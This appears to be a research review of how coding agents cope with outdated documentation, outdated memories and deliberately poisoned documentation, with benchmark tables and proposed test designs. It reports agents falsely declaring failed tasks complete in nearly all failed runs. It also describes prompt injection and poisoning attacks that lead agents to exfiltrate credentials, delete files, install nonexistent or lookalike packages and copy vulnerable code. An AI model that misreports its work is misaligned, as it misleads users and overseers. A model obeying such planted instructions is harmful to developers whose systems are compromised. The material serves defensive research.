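Few of these results show how an agent handles a change that its model never saw in training. DepBench's glob and OpenAI upgrades both target versions from 2023, long before GPT-5.5. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the public pull requests may have been in the training data. Blocking the original repository stops an agent from looking up the repair during the test, but not from recalling it from training. The failures are therefore more informative than the successes, since agents would probably do no better on upgrades that were new to them.

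RepoRescue provides some evidence that agents aren't just repeating memorized repairs. Agents did at least as well on its 47 abandoned Python projects, which their maintainers never later fixed, as on the full set. The agents may still have known about the underlying changes, such as the removal of the `cgi` module in Python 3.13. MigrationBench and FreshBrew provide even less evidence about how agents handle new changes, because Java 17 and 21 came out in 2021 and 2023. The JAX rewrites test whether an agent can move code between two well-known frameworks, which is a different skill from noticing that one of them has changed.

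Some of VulnBump's target versions were probably very recent. When the researchers ran their simple script three days after running the agents, Snyk already recommended newer versions for two of the 307 upgrades. But a new security release often doesn't change the API, and VulnBump doesn't report separate scores for changes after the training cutoff.

*Generative Compilation* (2026) looked for recent API changes in the 100 most downloaded Rust packages that had released a minor or major version in the previous six months. It then created 30 single-file programs that needed the changed APIs and removed the relevant function bodies for a model to rewrite. The model is much less likely to have learned such recent APIs in training, but the tasks don't test whether it can find and repair every affected part of an existing project.

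## What happens when the documentation or the agent's own notes are out of date?

Documentation helps an agent only if it fits the version the agent is working with. An agent should usually follow correct documentation over its own memory, but this habit does harm when the documentation describes another version, leaves something out or was never correct. These errors are unintentional, unlike deliberate alterations.

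### Kinds of error and how common they are

| Problem | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for another version | The README for glob 9 in a project that has glob 10 | The installed version number |
| Incomplete | "Priority is a number from 1 to 4", without which end is highest | The source code or a trial run |
| Never updated | A test command for a folder that has since moved | The current files |
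| Mistaken from the start | A rule that existing code already breaks | The code, though it may be the code that should change |

*Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) compared instruction files for agents from 3,346 open-source projects with the code. It estimated that 2.2 percent of 41,090 references to files and folders were real errors, compared with 3.5 percent in READMEs. Projects averaged about twelve such references, so this is roughly one error for every four projects. When code moved, maintainers corrected 61 percent of the references that became outdated, mostly in the same commit.

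Rules about which parts of a project may import which other parts were less accurate. Existing code already broke 33 of 184 such rules (18 percent) when they were written. These rules often describe the design a team wants rather than the one it has, so an agent can't conclude from a mismatch alone that a rule is out of date.

Instruction files can also name the wrong library version. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that for 13 days after the database company Supabase moved its dashboard to React 19, a skill file still listed the dashboard's version as React 18 and instructed agents to skip React 19 patterns.

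### Old code in the prompt

Many coding tools search a repository and add relevant snippets to the model's prompt. If the search index is older than the latest changes, a snippet may show an old version of a function. In May 2026, Weng, Yang and colleagues tested the effect of such snippets in *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion*.

They collected 17 changes to the parameters of helper functions in five Python projects. For each change, they took the old definition from the commit just before it and the current definition from the commit that made it. The model had to complete a short function that called the helper. The model received the current definition, the old one, both or neither, with no indication of their age.

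| Definition supplied | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B: old call | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B: current call | GPT-4.1 mini: old call | GPT-4.1 mini: current call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0 of 17 | 17 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 15 of 17 |
| Old | 15 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 13 of 17 | 1 of 17 |
| None | 0 of 17 | 1 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 1 of 17 |
| Both, in either order | 4 of 17 | – | 5 of 17 | – |

Weng and colleagues conclude that old code actively misleads a model, rather than just failing to give it the information it needs. The table supports this, but the practical harm is smaller than it looks, because models given no definition almost never wrote the current call either. Their calls matched neither version, whereas models given the old definition wrote a plausible call that used to work.

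In 22 of the 28 outdated answers, the model left out an argument that the current function requires. An agent that ran its code would notice most of these mistakes. The prompt also asked the models to use the supplied code, and they had no way of knowing it was old. The study is therefore better evidence of the errors an outdated search index can cause than of the judgment of an agent that can open the current file. It is also small, and the researchers checked the calls by matching them against patterns, without running them.

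### Wrong version or too little detail

An agent with web search can look up information for the wrong version of a library. In a BeyondSWE task described by Chen and colleagues, an agent had to repair how behave-django, a testing tool, loads its test data. The project used an old version of Django, but the agent assumed a newer one without checking and searched for information about that. It then changed the setup method `_pre_setup` to belong to the whole test class instead of to each individual test. The tests failed because the old Django needed the original form.

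This error began with a wrong assumption that the agent made before searching. The agent then searched for material that fitted the assumption. A single command to show the installed version could have prevented this.

In another BeyondSWE task, accurate but incomplete documentation misled the agent. The agent had to extend Siphon, a library for downloading weather data, so that it could request data from all stations at once. It looked for the weather service's source code but found only a help page, where it read that a request could contain "just a timestamp". The page had no instructions for handling the parameter that normally names a station. The agent left the parameter out in some cases, which was partly right, but it missed special cases that it could have found in the source code.

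### Project notes that nobody updated

A project's own notes can fall out of date in the same way. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes a multiplayer simulation whose 108,000 lines of C# were all written by Claude Code under one developer's direction. The project had 34 specification documents for agents to consult. At least twice, an outdated document led an agent to write code that conflicted with recent changes. In one case, a document about combat still listed old data fields, so the agent wrote code that calculated damage through a deprecated part of the program. The code looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing.

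Two known cases in 283 sessions is not many, but the count excludes any errors that nobody noticed. Vasilopoulos also spent one to two hours a week keeping the documents current and wrote a script that warns when code changes but its document doesn't. A project with less upkeep would probably have more trouble.

In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled test of how outdated lines in these files affect coding agents. They took three real examples from open-source projects: a test command, the location of a file and a procedure for adding a component. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fixed bugs in these projects with the line left as it was, corrected or removed, across 732 runs.

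The agents fixed the bug in nearly every run, whichever version of the line they had. They used the outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs and the outdated procedure in 55 of 80, but never went to the outdated file location, which none of the bugs required. The outdated test command pointed to a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests. The agents had shortened its output with a second command, and because that command succeeded, the harness did not report an error. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command, the first check after the fix ran no tests.

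The agents usually noticed the problem and found the right folder within a few steps. Sonnet used a median of 7.8 tool calls with the outdated command and 5.8 with the corrected one. The difference is small, but it may recur in every later session, because no agent corrected the instruction file in any of the 732 runs. Agents mentioned the problem in the final report in only 21 of the 133 runs that used an outdated path.

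Outdated instructions about how to write code do more damage than outdated paths, because the agent can follow them without getting an error. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and the existing code used another, such as `print` versus `logging`. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol followed the file in 90.1 percent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

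Adding a sentence to the user's own instruction file that told agents to follow the code when it disagreed with the documentation raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2 to 91.4 percent. This was the right outcome here because the file was the outdated source in every project. In real migrations, the code is often the outdated source. A team may document the new API before updating the old calls, and an agent given this instruction might then keep writing the old calls.

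### Experience with an older version

Many agents keep notes, scripts or long conversations to reuse what worked before, but these can also mislead an agent if the tool has since changed. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Experience Rot*.

The agent worked with a purpose-built calendar, task list and mail client, each of which had two versions that differed in one detail. For example, the calendar's field for participants was called `attendees` in one version and `guests` in the other. The agent reached these services through tools defined in the style of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside software. It could search the current version's documentation at any time and read back what the service had stored.

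The changes raised no errors. If the agent sent `attendees` to a calendar that expected `guests`, the calendar returned a success response and stored an event without participants. Other changes altered the meaning of a number, such as whether priority 1 or priority 4 was the highest.

Xu and colleagues compared three groups of runs on the same final tasks:

- No experience: the agent had not used the service before.
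- Valid experience: the agent had just completed a similar task with the same version.
- Outdated experience: the agent had just completed a similar task with the other version.

The agent always did the earlier task itself, and a run counted only if that task succeeded. The six models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Inkling, MiniMax-M3, Muse-Glimmer-30B and Qwen3.8-Flash. The documentation either was complete or gave only a number's range and not its meaning.

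| Documentation and change | No experience | Valid experience | Outdated experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete, meaning of a number | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete, new field or value only in the documentation | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete, new field or value also in the tool definition | 100% | 100% | 49% |
| Complete, meaning of a number | 88% | 100% | 42% |

Part of the gap in the first row, the most striking of the results, comes from the design. The agents could not look up the meaning, so those without experience had to guess, and their first attempt was right about half the time. Agents with outdated experience had learned a rule that was always wrong for the final task. The earlier request had stated that rule explicitly, and nothing in the documentation contradicted it, so reusing it was reasonable.

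The rows for complete documentation are better evidence of a fault in the agents, because the answer was available. In the third row, the answer was in the tool definition that the agent received with the task. In one run, the GLM agent noticed that the definition no longer listed the field it had used, but used it anyway.

### Why the agents didn't notice

When only the documentation listed the fields, agents without experience from an earlier task always searched it before making any changes. Agents with experience, whether valid or outdated, did so in at most 6 percent of runs in any setting. Their written reasoning mentioned the earlier task about equally often when the experience was valid and when it was outdated (24 and 25 percent of runs with written reasoning), so they apparently couldn't tell whether their experience still applied.

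More experience made this worse. With complete documentation, the success rate after a change fell from 46 percent with one earlier task to 33 percent with three and 26 percent with ten. The problem was less severe, but still present, when the agent started a new session with saved notes. On tasks that required information from the earlier session, agents with outdated experience succeeded 47 percent of the time if they still had the conversation, 72 percent with a memory file and 61 percent with a script they had saved as a skill.

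The user would rarely have learned of the failure, because the agent usually reported that the task was done. It did so in 347 of the 348 failed runs with outdated experience and complete documentation, and in 92 percent of those with incomplete documentation.

The models differed mainly in whether they read back the stored result. Qwen3.8-Flash read it back after every change and succeeded in all runs where the tools had full definitions and the documentation was complete. MiniMax-M3 never did and succeeded in 5 percent of those runs. Across the six models, 94 of the 97 runs that made an outdated call and then read back the result succeeded, compared with 1 of the 184 that did not read it back.

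### What helped

Xu and colleagues then tried several remedies on agents with outdated experience.

| Remedy | Success, complete documentation | Model calls | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
| Version number and notice of an update | 50% | 3.9 | – | – |
| Instruction to read the documentation, in the system prompt | 29% | 4.0 | – | – |
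| Instruction to read the documentation, next to the request | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
| The service returns what it has stored | 79% | 4.6 | – | – |
| Instruction to check the stored result and correct it | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |

Whether agents read the documentation depended heavily on where the instruction to read it appeared. When it was in the system prompt, which holds standing instructions for the whole session, 98 percent of agents followed it during the earlier task but only 4 percent did during the final one. When it was next to the final request, every agent searched the documentation. Agents then solved nearly all of the tasks if the documentation contained the answer, but searching helped them solve almost no additional tasks if it didn't.

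When the documentation was incomplete, checking the result worked better because it doesn't depend on what someone has written down. The services displayed the stored data in plain terms, such as "Highest" or the names of the participants. An agent could compare this with the request, notice an error and try again. Agents usually made the outdated call first and corrected it afterwards.

With complete documentation, this took 6.5 model calls per task, compared with 2.9 for agents with valid experience. With incomplete documentation, it took 10.6, compared with 3.1. The extra calls include both the check and the repair. The study did not measure how many extra calls the same instruction requires when nothing has changed, which matters to anyone considering using it all the time.

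Even when the service returned the stored data without the agent requesting it, 77 runs failed. In 59 of them, the agent received data that showed the mistake but made no further changes.

How researchers create the earlier experience also affects how often agents succeed. When researchers wrote the earlier task themselves and included a step that checked its result, agents copied the check and succeeded 88 percent of the time after a change, compared with 46 percent when the agents had done the earlier task themselves. A test that used such a researcher-written history would miss most of these failures.

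### How far this applies to libraries

*Experience Rot* assumes that real services often accept outdated requests without an error. It cites *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), in which 44 of 61 altered test requests failed silently when the constraint was stated only in prose, compared with none of 111 when a program could check the constraint. *Experience Rot* reports these figures as counts of constraints, but they are counts of requests, which covered 71 parameters from 27 companies.

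In one example, a search for people with the job level `vp` returned 28,417 results, while `vice_president` returned no results and no error. The schema, the machine-readable description of the service, did not list the accepted values, so software could not automatically reject a wrong one. Li and colleagues then gave twelve models a parameter whose description included only one example of an accepted value. The models chose a wrong value in all 88 attempts. After the researchers added the full list to the schema, the models chose a wrong value in 0 of 89 attempts.

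The contrast is weaker evidence about the companies than it seems. All requests went through Monid, a platform run by an organization the authors are affiliated with, and Monid's own checks produced 110 of the 111 errors. The result shows that a checker can enforce rules in the schema, but not that the services behind it would have reported the same mistakes. The sample also included only inexpensive services available through Monid.

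The failure rates in *Experience Rot* don't apply directly to library upgrades. Its services were small, built for the test and changed in only one detail at a time. A service can also change between two requests, while an installed library normally stays the same until someone upgrades it. With an installed library, an agent can read the source code, and many outdated calls cause an error.

The closest equivalent is an agent that takes notes in a project with one version of a library and reuses them after an upgrade or in another project. To check the result, such an agent would run the code and compare what it does with what the user wanted. In the glob upgrade, an agent that only confirmed the program found all the files would miss that they now arrive in a different order.

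## What happens when someone alters the documentation to mislead the agent?

The errors in the previous section were accidental, but someone can also alter documentation deliberately to make its reader write harmful code or take harmful actions. Documentation altered this way is called poisoned documentation. An agent that trusts current documentation over its own memory also trusts everyone who can edit that documentation.

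### Who can change what an agent reads

| What the agent reads | Who could alter it |
|---|---|
| Official documentation | The maintainers, contributors whose changes they accept, and anyone who takes over a maintainer's account |
| A service that collects documentation for agents | Anyone who can register a library or contribute a page |
| A project's README and setup files | Contributors, or whoever published the copy that the user downloaded |
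| Forum answers and public code | Almost anyone |
| Instruction files on the user's computer | Any person or program that can save a file there |

An attacker may want the agent to write bad code, such as a function with a security hole or an import of a malicious package. The harm then comes later, when someone runs the program. Or the attacker may want the agent to use its tools to do harm right away, such as by sending out passwords or deleting files. Installing a package can serve both aims, because many packages run code during installation.

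### Context7 and harmful actions

Context7, run by Upstash, sends current library documentation to coding agents through the Model Context Protocol. It also lets library maintainers add instructions for agents. Until February 2026, it passed these instructions on unchanged, and anyone with a GitHub account could register a library.

*CVE-2026-75130 Detail* (2026), the official entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a prompt injection flaw in Context7 versions up to 2.1.2. In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions hidden in text it was only supposed to use as reference material. An attacker could make an agent send credentials from the developer's files to an outside service and delete files, even though the developer had only asked about a library. Researchers at Noma Security, who found the flaw, demonstrated both effects in a test, according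 to Infosecurity Magazine's *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks*.

The record lists the flaw's severity as 6.4 out of 10, or medium. That score comes from the security company VulnCheck, and NVD has not published its own. VulnCheck's advisory, *Context7 2.1.2 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions*, credits Eli Ainhorn of Noma with the discovery. "Medium" may understate the flaw's effect on victims, because the detailed rating lists no damage to Context7 itself but high potential damage to connected systems, including the developer's computer.

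Noma disclosed the flaw to Upstash on 18 February. Upstash started work the next day and released a fix on 23 February. The fix sanitizes the instructions and adds other safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine reports no evidence of real attacks. The official record did not appear until August.

### Context Hub and a package that didn't exist

Context Hub is an open-source tool that gives agents API documentation written by its community. In March 2026, Shmueli tested what would happen if an altered guide got into its collection (*"Stack Overflow for AI Agents" Sounds Great*, 2026). The test used two altered guides, one for the banking service Plaid and one for the payment service Stripe. Each presented a nonexistent package as a normal requirement, with a request that the agent record it in CLAUDE.md, the project's instruction file. Shmueli served the guides from a local copy and never uploaded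 them.

Claude Code set up a small project in 240 runs, 80 with each of three Claude models. Shmueli doesn't give the models' version numbers.

| Runs out of 40 | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaid: package added to the project's code and dependencies | 40 | 21 | 0 |
| Plaid: package added to CLAUDE.md | 35 | 23 | 0 |
| Plaid: user warned | 0 | 19 | 30 |
| Stripe: package added to the project's code and dependencies | 40 | 14 | 0 |
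| Stripe: package added to CLAUDE.md | 36 | 23 | 15 |
| Stripe: user warned | 0 | 19 | 9 |

In some runs, Sonnet warned about the package but added it anyway. More reasoning helped Sonnet, which added the package in 24 of 40 runs at the two lower reasoning settings and 11 of 40 at the two higher ones. Haiku added it in every run at every setting. Opus never added the package to the code, but in 15 of the Stripe runs it wrote the package into CLAUDE.md. A later session, perhaps with a weaker model, would then treat the package as one of the project's own requirements.

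These rates probably overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the prompt told the agents to follow the setup steps in the documentation. The test also skipped human review, so it doesn't show whether Context Hub's maintainers would have accepted the guides. However, Shmueli found three security-related pull requests that had received no review, while documentation changes were merged within hours. Shmueli develops LAP, an open-source competitor to Context Hub. A script counted the results by searching for exact names, so this competing interest is more likely to have affected the choice of prompts and guides than the counts.

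### Altered entries in a searchable collection

Two controlled studies tested models that receive search results from a database of code and documentation. In one, *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) tried to make the model import a lookalike of a popular package. Without knowing the exact questions users would ask, they altered existing documents so that searches would rank them highly and the model would prefer the lookalike. An attack succeeded if the model's code imported the lookalike.

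The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the packages they tried in each language.

| Model | Python | Rust | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0–27% | 6–29% | 0–5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12–68% | 10–63% | 5–10% |
| GPT-4o | 0–47% | 10–67% | 1–12% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0–53% | 10–65% | 0–10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0–27% | 6–47% | 4–16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0–33% | 50–96% | 5–14% |

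The paper's abstract reports success rates above 50 percent for matplotlib and seaborn, two Python libraries for drawing charts. For matplotlib, only GPT-4o mini exceeded 50 percent. For seaborn, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 did so with one of the five lookalike names. The seaborn rates seem to be based on only 15 requests each, since they all match whole numbers out of 15.

An attacker wouldn't need to alter much of the database. In a test with matplotlib, the attack's success rate began to rise once about 3 percent of the documents that mentioned the library were altered, or 0.01 percent of the whole database. Ordinary quality checks would probably miss the attack, because automated tools found no significant difference between code written from altered and unaltered documents.

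In *CodePoisonRAG*, Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko (2026) tried to introduce a security weakness into the code itself, which requires no malicious package. They added 85 altered Java and C examples to a database of 12,053 sound ones. Each altered example did a common job but contained one of ten known types of weakness and a comment claiming it was safe. They tested three fairly small open models, with and without CodeGuarder, a defense that adds security advice to the prompt.

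| Answers with the intended weakness | Qwen 3.5 9B | Code Llama 13B | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered examples | 80% | 93% | 80% |
| Altered examples and CodeGuarder | 40% | 71% | 60% |
| Sound examples only | – | 29% | – |

As the last row shows, Code Llama produced the same weaknesses in 25 of 85 answers when nobody had altered anything, so the attack accounts for roughly two thirds of the 93 percent. The model mostly copied the example, and the false comments contributed little, since 77 of 85 attacks succeeded without them and 79 with them.

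Another language model judged whether each answer was vulnerable, and the results depended heavily on which model was used. Switching to a second judge raised Qwen's measured rate of vulnerable answers from 80 to 100 percent without the defense, and from 40 to 61 percent with it.

### How closely these laboratory systems resemble agents

In both studies, a search picked a few entries from a fixed database and the model answered once. A coding agent can choose its own sources, open the installed package and run its code. This should help it notice a package that doesn't exist, but helps less against a vulnerable function, which usually works as requested and passes the tests.

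The search setup also favored the attacker. Ye and colleagues designed their documents using one search model. When the database used a different one, the success rate for a lookalike of pandas on GPT-4o mini fell from 36 percent to between 1 and 30 percent. Real databases are much larger than the one tested and often sort their results a second time. Ye and colleagues report examples of successful attacks on the coding tools Cursor and Copilot, but no success rate.

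In *CodePoisonRAG*, every request matched the task of one altered example, except for 50 that the researchers had not planned for. On those 50, an altered example reached the model only 8 times, and 6 of those 8 answers were vulnerable. An attacker will therefore do much better by guessing the request correctly.

In a third study, *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) altered only the README or setup files of small Python projects and then asked deployed agents to install everything the projects needed. They counted an attack as caught only if the agent avoided or reported it before installation. These are results for six of the nine combinations of model and harness.

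| Attacks caught | Obvious misspelling | Plausible variant of a name | Untrusted website as source | Untrusted source hidden in a file | Version with a known vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Code | 30/30 | 30/30 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0/30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Copilot CLI | 30/30 | 30/30 | 10/10 | 3/10 | 0/30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 29/30 | 19/30 | 0/10 | 3/10 | 0/30 |
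| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Copilot CLI | 30/30 | 25/30 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 0/30 |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 30/30 | 29/30 | 0/10 | 1/10 | 0/30 |
| Cursor, automatic model choice | 29/30 | 2/30 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/30 |

The agents were good at noticing wrong names but often accepted a real name from the wrong source. The harness made a large difference, though neither Claude Code nor Copilot CLI was always safer. Sonnet 4.6 caught the untrusted website in every Copilot CLI run but in no Claude Code run.

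The last column is harder to interpret, because many honest projects also list an old version with a known vulnerability, and an agent that installs it is following the project's specification. Still, the models often had the relevant knowledge. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 named the vulnerability in 28 of 30 runs, but only after installation. Sonnet 4.6 refused to install one such version in all 10 runs when the prompt explicitly told it to check versions, compared with 2 of 10 without that instruction.

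### Evidence from real companies

Agents inside companies also install packages because documentation names them. *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026) summarizes a scan that the researcher Alon Hertz ran on 6,214 websites belonging to defense contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. Hertz found 120 documentation files for agents that named packages or web domains nobody had registered. These were apparently honest mistakes, but anyone could have registered the names.

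Hertz registered some of them and published harmless packages that reported each installation. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company in under an hour, and dozens more followed. Agents including Claude, Codex and Hermes ran the installations, but the reports don't show whether a person had approved them first.

At least one case also involved a real malicious package. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, reports that in October Forever Security found a planted file in a customer's Downloads folder with instructions for coding agents to install a package already known to be malicious. Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any code ran, and it couldn't determine where the file came from. Although the file contained agent instructions rather than library documentation, an agent may read both in the same session.

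### Defenses and their limits

Maintainers can ship documentation inside the package, as Next.js now does, so the agent doesn't need a separate service. If they also sign the package, software can check who published it and whether anyone has changed it since. A signature doesn't show that the contents are trustworthy, and it may not help if an attacker controls the publisher's account. Bagmar and Saraf mention a 2026 attack on the Python package LiteLLM in which malicious versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times in under three hours.

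The agent's software also has to carry out the check. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI that researchers disclosed in September. Plugin marketplaces had tied each plugin to a reviewed version, but the agents never verified that the files they received matched that version.

Human review can stop a bad change before publication if reviewers take documentation seriously. Bagmar and Saraf point out that projects often merge documentation changes automatically. Provenance, a record of where a text comes from, helps readers decide whether to trust it, but only if someone verifies the record. On Context Hub, contributors could label their own documents as official. Noma's researchers warned that attackers can also manipulate popularity rankings and trust scores on a service like Context7.

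A harness can tell the model to treat retrieved text as information and ignore any instructions in it. This suits cases like Context7, because a question about a library gives an agent no reason to delete files. It works less well against bad code. A false statement about which package to use is information, so the instruction doesn't exclude it, and ordinary documentation contains many commands that the agent is supposed to run. Bagmar and Saraf cite a study in which openly malicious instructions never succeeded against strong defenses, while the same attack hidden in documentation succeeded 11.6 to 33.5 percent of the time. In their own tests, every agent refused to install a package that an error message recommended, but most accepted an untrusted source from the project's files.

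A package allow-list lets the agent install only approved packages. It would have blocked the invented packages in the Context Hub test and the lookalikes in *ImportSnare*, but not the vulnerable functions in *CodePoisonRAG*. Someone also has to approve every new package, and Ye and colleagues worry that strict lists would push models even further toward a few popular libraries.

Automatic checks before installation are less restrictive. Bagmar and Saraf's check looks at a package's name, age, source and known vulnerabilities. It caught 10 of the 11 attacks they tried it on, missing only the package from the error message, which existed and looked normal. It also wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages. They had designed the check for those same 11 attacks, so it may do worse on others.

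Restricted permissions limit the damage even when the agent follows the altered documentation. The Context7 demonstration needed access to credentials, a network connection and the right to delete files. A harness could withhold the credentials, require confirmation before deletions and allow connections only to approved addresses. These restrictions do little against bad code the agent writes, however, because the finished program may later run on a server with its own permissions.

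### When memory helps and when it misleads

An agent can check documentation against what it learned in training, which an attacker can't change by editing a web page. This check seems to work best when the change is implausible and the subject is well known. Nearly all of the agents that Bagmar and Saraf tested recognized obvious misspellings of popular packages. In *ImportSnare*, misspelled names also tended to be less effective than names that suggested a safer or newer version of the real package.

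A model isn't always more likely to warn about a fake package when the service is better known. In the Context Hub test, Opus warned about the fake package in 30 of 40 Plaid runs but only 9 of 40 Stripe runs, although Stripe is better known than Plaid. Shmueli suggests that an extra package seems more plausible for a service that already has many. The two guides also differed in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

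Real changes made after the training cutoff can look just as implausible. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) presents a tool that compares every dependency an agent declares with the package registry, the official list of published releases. If the version is out of date, the tool blocks the edit and gives the latest one. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in the OpenCode harness, sometimes mistook these correct messages for an attack. This suspicion appeared in 9 of 30 runs with GitHub Actions, a service for automating builds and tests, and in 2 runs with Maven. In one run, the model's reasoning was that version 7 of a component didn't exist, though it did, and that the message might be a prompt injection. In two runs, the model kept the outdated version because it treated the message as suspect.

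Without the tool, the same model had written outdated versions in all 30 of its GitHub Actions runs. Its memory therefore caused both the original error and its resistance to correcting it. Such an agent would appear careful on a test that rewarded only suspicion.

Claude Opus 5.5 accepted the same kind of message without voicing suspicion, but it was running in Claude Code, which labels the source of such messages and includes an instruction to treat them as coming from the user. OpenCode presented them as error messages of unknown origin. Sharma and colleagues changed both the model and the harness, so their results can't show which change caused the difference.

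In another run, DeepSeek compared the suggested versions with the official ones on GitHub, found that they matched, and accepted them. Checking is better than trusting either the message or the model's memory, but it works only for facts that an independent source can confirm. For example, an agent can use a registry to confirm that a release exists, but not that the code example on a documentation page is safe to copy.

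## How should a test separate following documentation from remembering it?

A test can separate following documentation from remembering it if it varies the installed library and the documentation independently. A coding agent should follow documentation that fits the installed library and reject documentation that doesn't, but few of the tests discussed so far can show whether an agent does both. Many use real library changes that the model may remember, and most supply only correct documentation.

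### Crossing the library with the documentation

For a given model, an API is in one of four states:

- Unchanged. The old code is still right, as with SHA-256 hashing.
- Changed before the training cutoff. For any recent model, glob's move to named exports is an example.
- Changed after the training cutoff. The model can have learned only the old form.
- Changed only in a private copy. The researchers edit the library themselves and don't publish the result.

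Suppose researchers copy glob and rename its option `ignore`, which lists files to skip, to `exclude`. Their copy still accepts the old name without an error but does nothing with it. A program written from memory will then run and include files that it should have skipped. The agent can work on this copy with six kinds of documentation:

| Documentation | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| None | No text about the option |
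| Available | A correct README that it has to find and open |
| In the prompt | The correct README entry, next to the request |
| Wrong version | The public README, which lists `ignore` |
| Mistaken | A README that lists `omit`, a name that no version accepts |
| Altered | A correct README with an added instruction to install a harmful package |

Four states and six kinds of documentation make 24 combinations. The most useful comparisons between them change one thing at a time:

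| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| Unchanged or changed before the cutoff, no documentation | How well the model keeps versions apart in memory |
| Changed before or after the cutoff, no documentation | How much training on the change helped |
| Private copy, no documentation or in the prompt | Whether the agent can use documentation without help from memory |
| Private copy, in the prompt or available | How much it loses by having to find the documentation |
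| Private copy, available or wrong version | Whether it checks that a document fits the installed package |
| Private copy, available or altered | Whether a harmful instruction gets through when the rest is right |
| Original library or private copy, mistaken documentation | Whether it resists errors by remembering or by checking |

An agent can reject a wrong document by remembering the right answer or by checking the code, and the last comparison helps separate the two. If the README for the original glob lists `omit` and the agent writes `ignore`, it may simply have remembered the option. With the private copy, the remembered option is wrong too, so an agent that writes `exclude` has probably read the package or run the code. Pairing the private copy with the public README is an even harder test, because the README matches the model's memory and both are wrong.

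Researchers can also set the same task with the original library and with a privately edited copy, so that only the edit differs. Comparing changes made before the cutoff with changes made after it is less reliable, because the APIs are different and the newer ones are rarer in public code.

Before an agent sees any task, researchers should check that the reference solution passes with the edited library and that the old code fails. DepBench runs a similar check for real upgrades, using four combinations of patches.

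### Why "after the cutoff" expires

A library change counts as "after the cutoff" only until a model with a later cutoff arrives. Anthropic lists a cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, its successor came out on 1 September 2026, twelve weeks after Fable 5's release, with a cutoff of June 2026. A library change from March 2026 was therefore new to the first model, but the second had probably trained on it.

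The cutoff can move much further from one model to the next. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a listed cutoff of February 2025, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gives June 2026 for Claude Haiku 5.5, so sixteen months of library changes are no longer new to the later model. The 270 changes in *When LLMs Lag Behind* are also too old to count as new for Haiku 5.5, because the paper came out in April 2026, before that model's cutoff.

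A model can also learn a test's tasks during retraining. In Microsoft's *What AI benchmarks are not telling you* (2026), Mastykarz points out that many benchmark tasks come from public repositories and that their overlap with training data grows with each generation of models.

Published cutoffs are also imprecise. Anthropic lists a "reliable knowledge cutoff" for Haiku 4.5, the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable, but its training data runs five months later, to July 2025. Haiku 4.5 may have learned some API changes from those months and not others.

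*LLMLagBench* found that a model's knowledge of events can drop months before its declared cutoff. It asked models 1,713 questions about news events, scored each answer from 0 to 2, and looked for sudden drops in the scores by event date. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 for events up to February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Its declared cutoff of January 2025 fits the second drop but doesn't reveal the first. For GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came in September 2023, about ten months before the cutoff OpenAI declared.

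*Dated Data* (2024) found that collections of web pages contain material older than their collection date, and that removing duplicates causes further complications. A model with a recent cutoff can therefore have been trained mostly on older versions of a page.

Researchers can question the model directly, rather than rely on dates, to find out whether a change is new to it. The signature questions that Cipollone and colleagues use would work well for this. If a model can produce the new form in several attempts without tools, the change isn't new to it. Failure is weaker evidence that the change is new, since a model may recognize a name in an error message that it couldn't recall unprompted.

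### Invented changes

A model cannot have learned a library change made after its training ended. Liu, Pandit and colleagues (2024) invented the changes in *CodeUpdateArena* because they expected the next generation of models to train on any real ones. The benchmark contains 161 updates to 54 functions from seven Python packages, with 670 programming tasks that use the updated functions.

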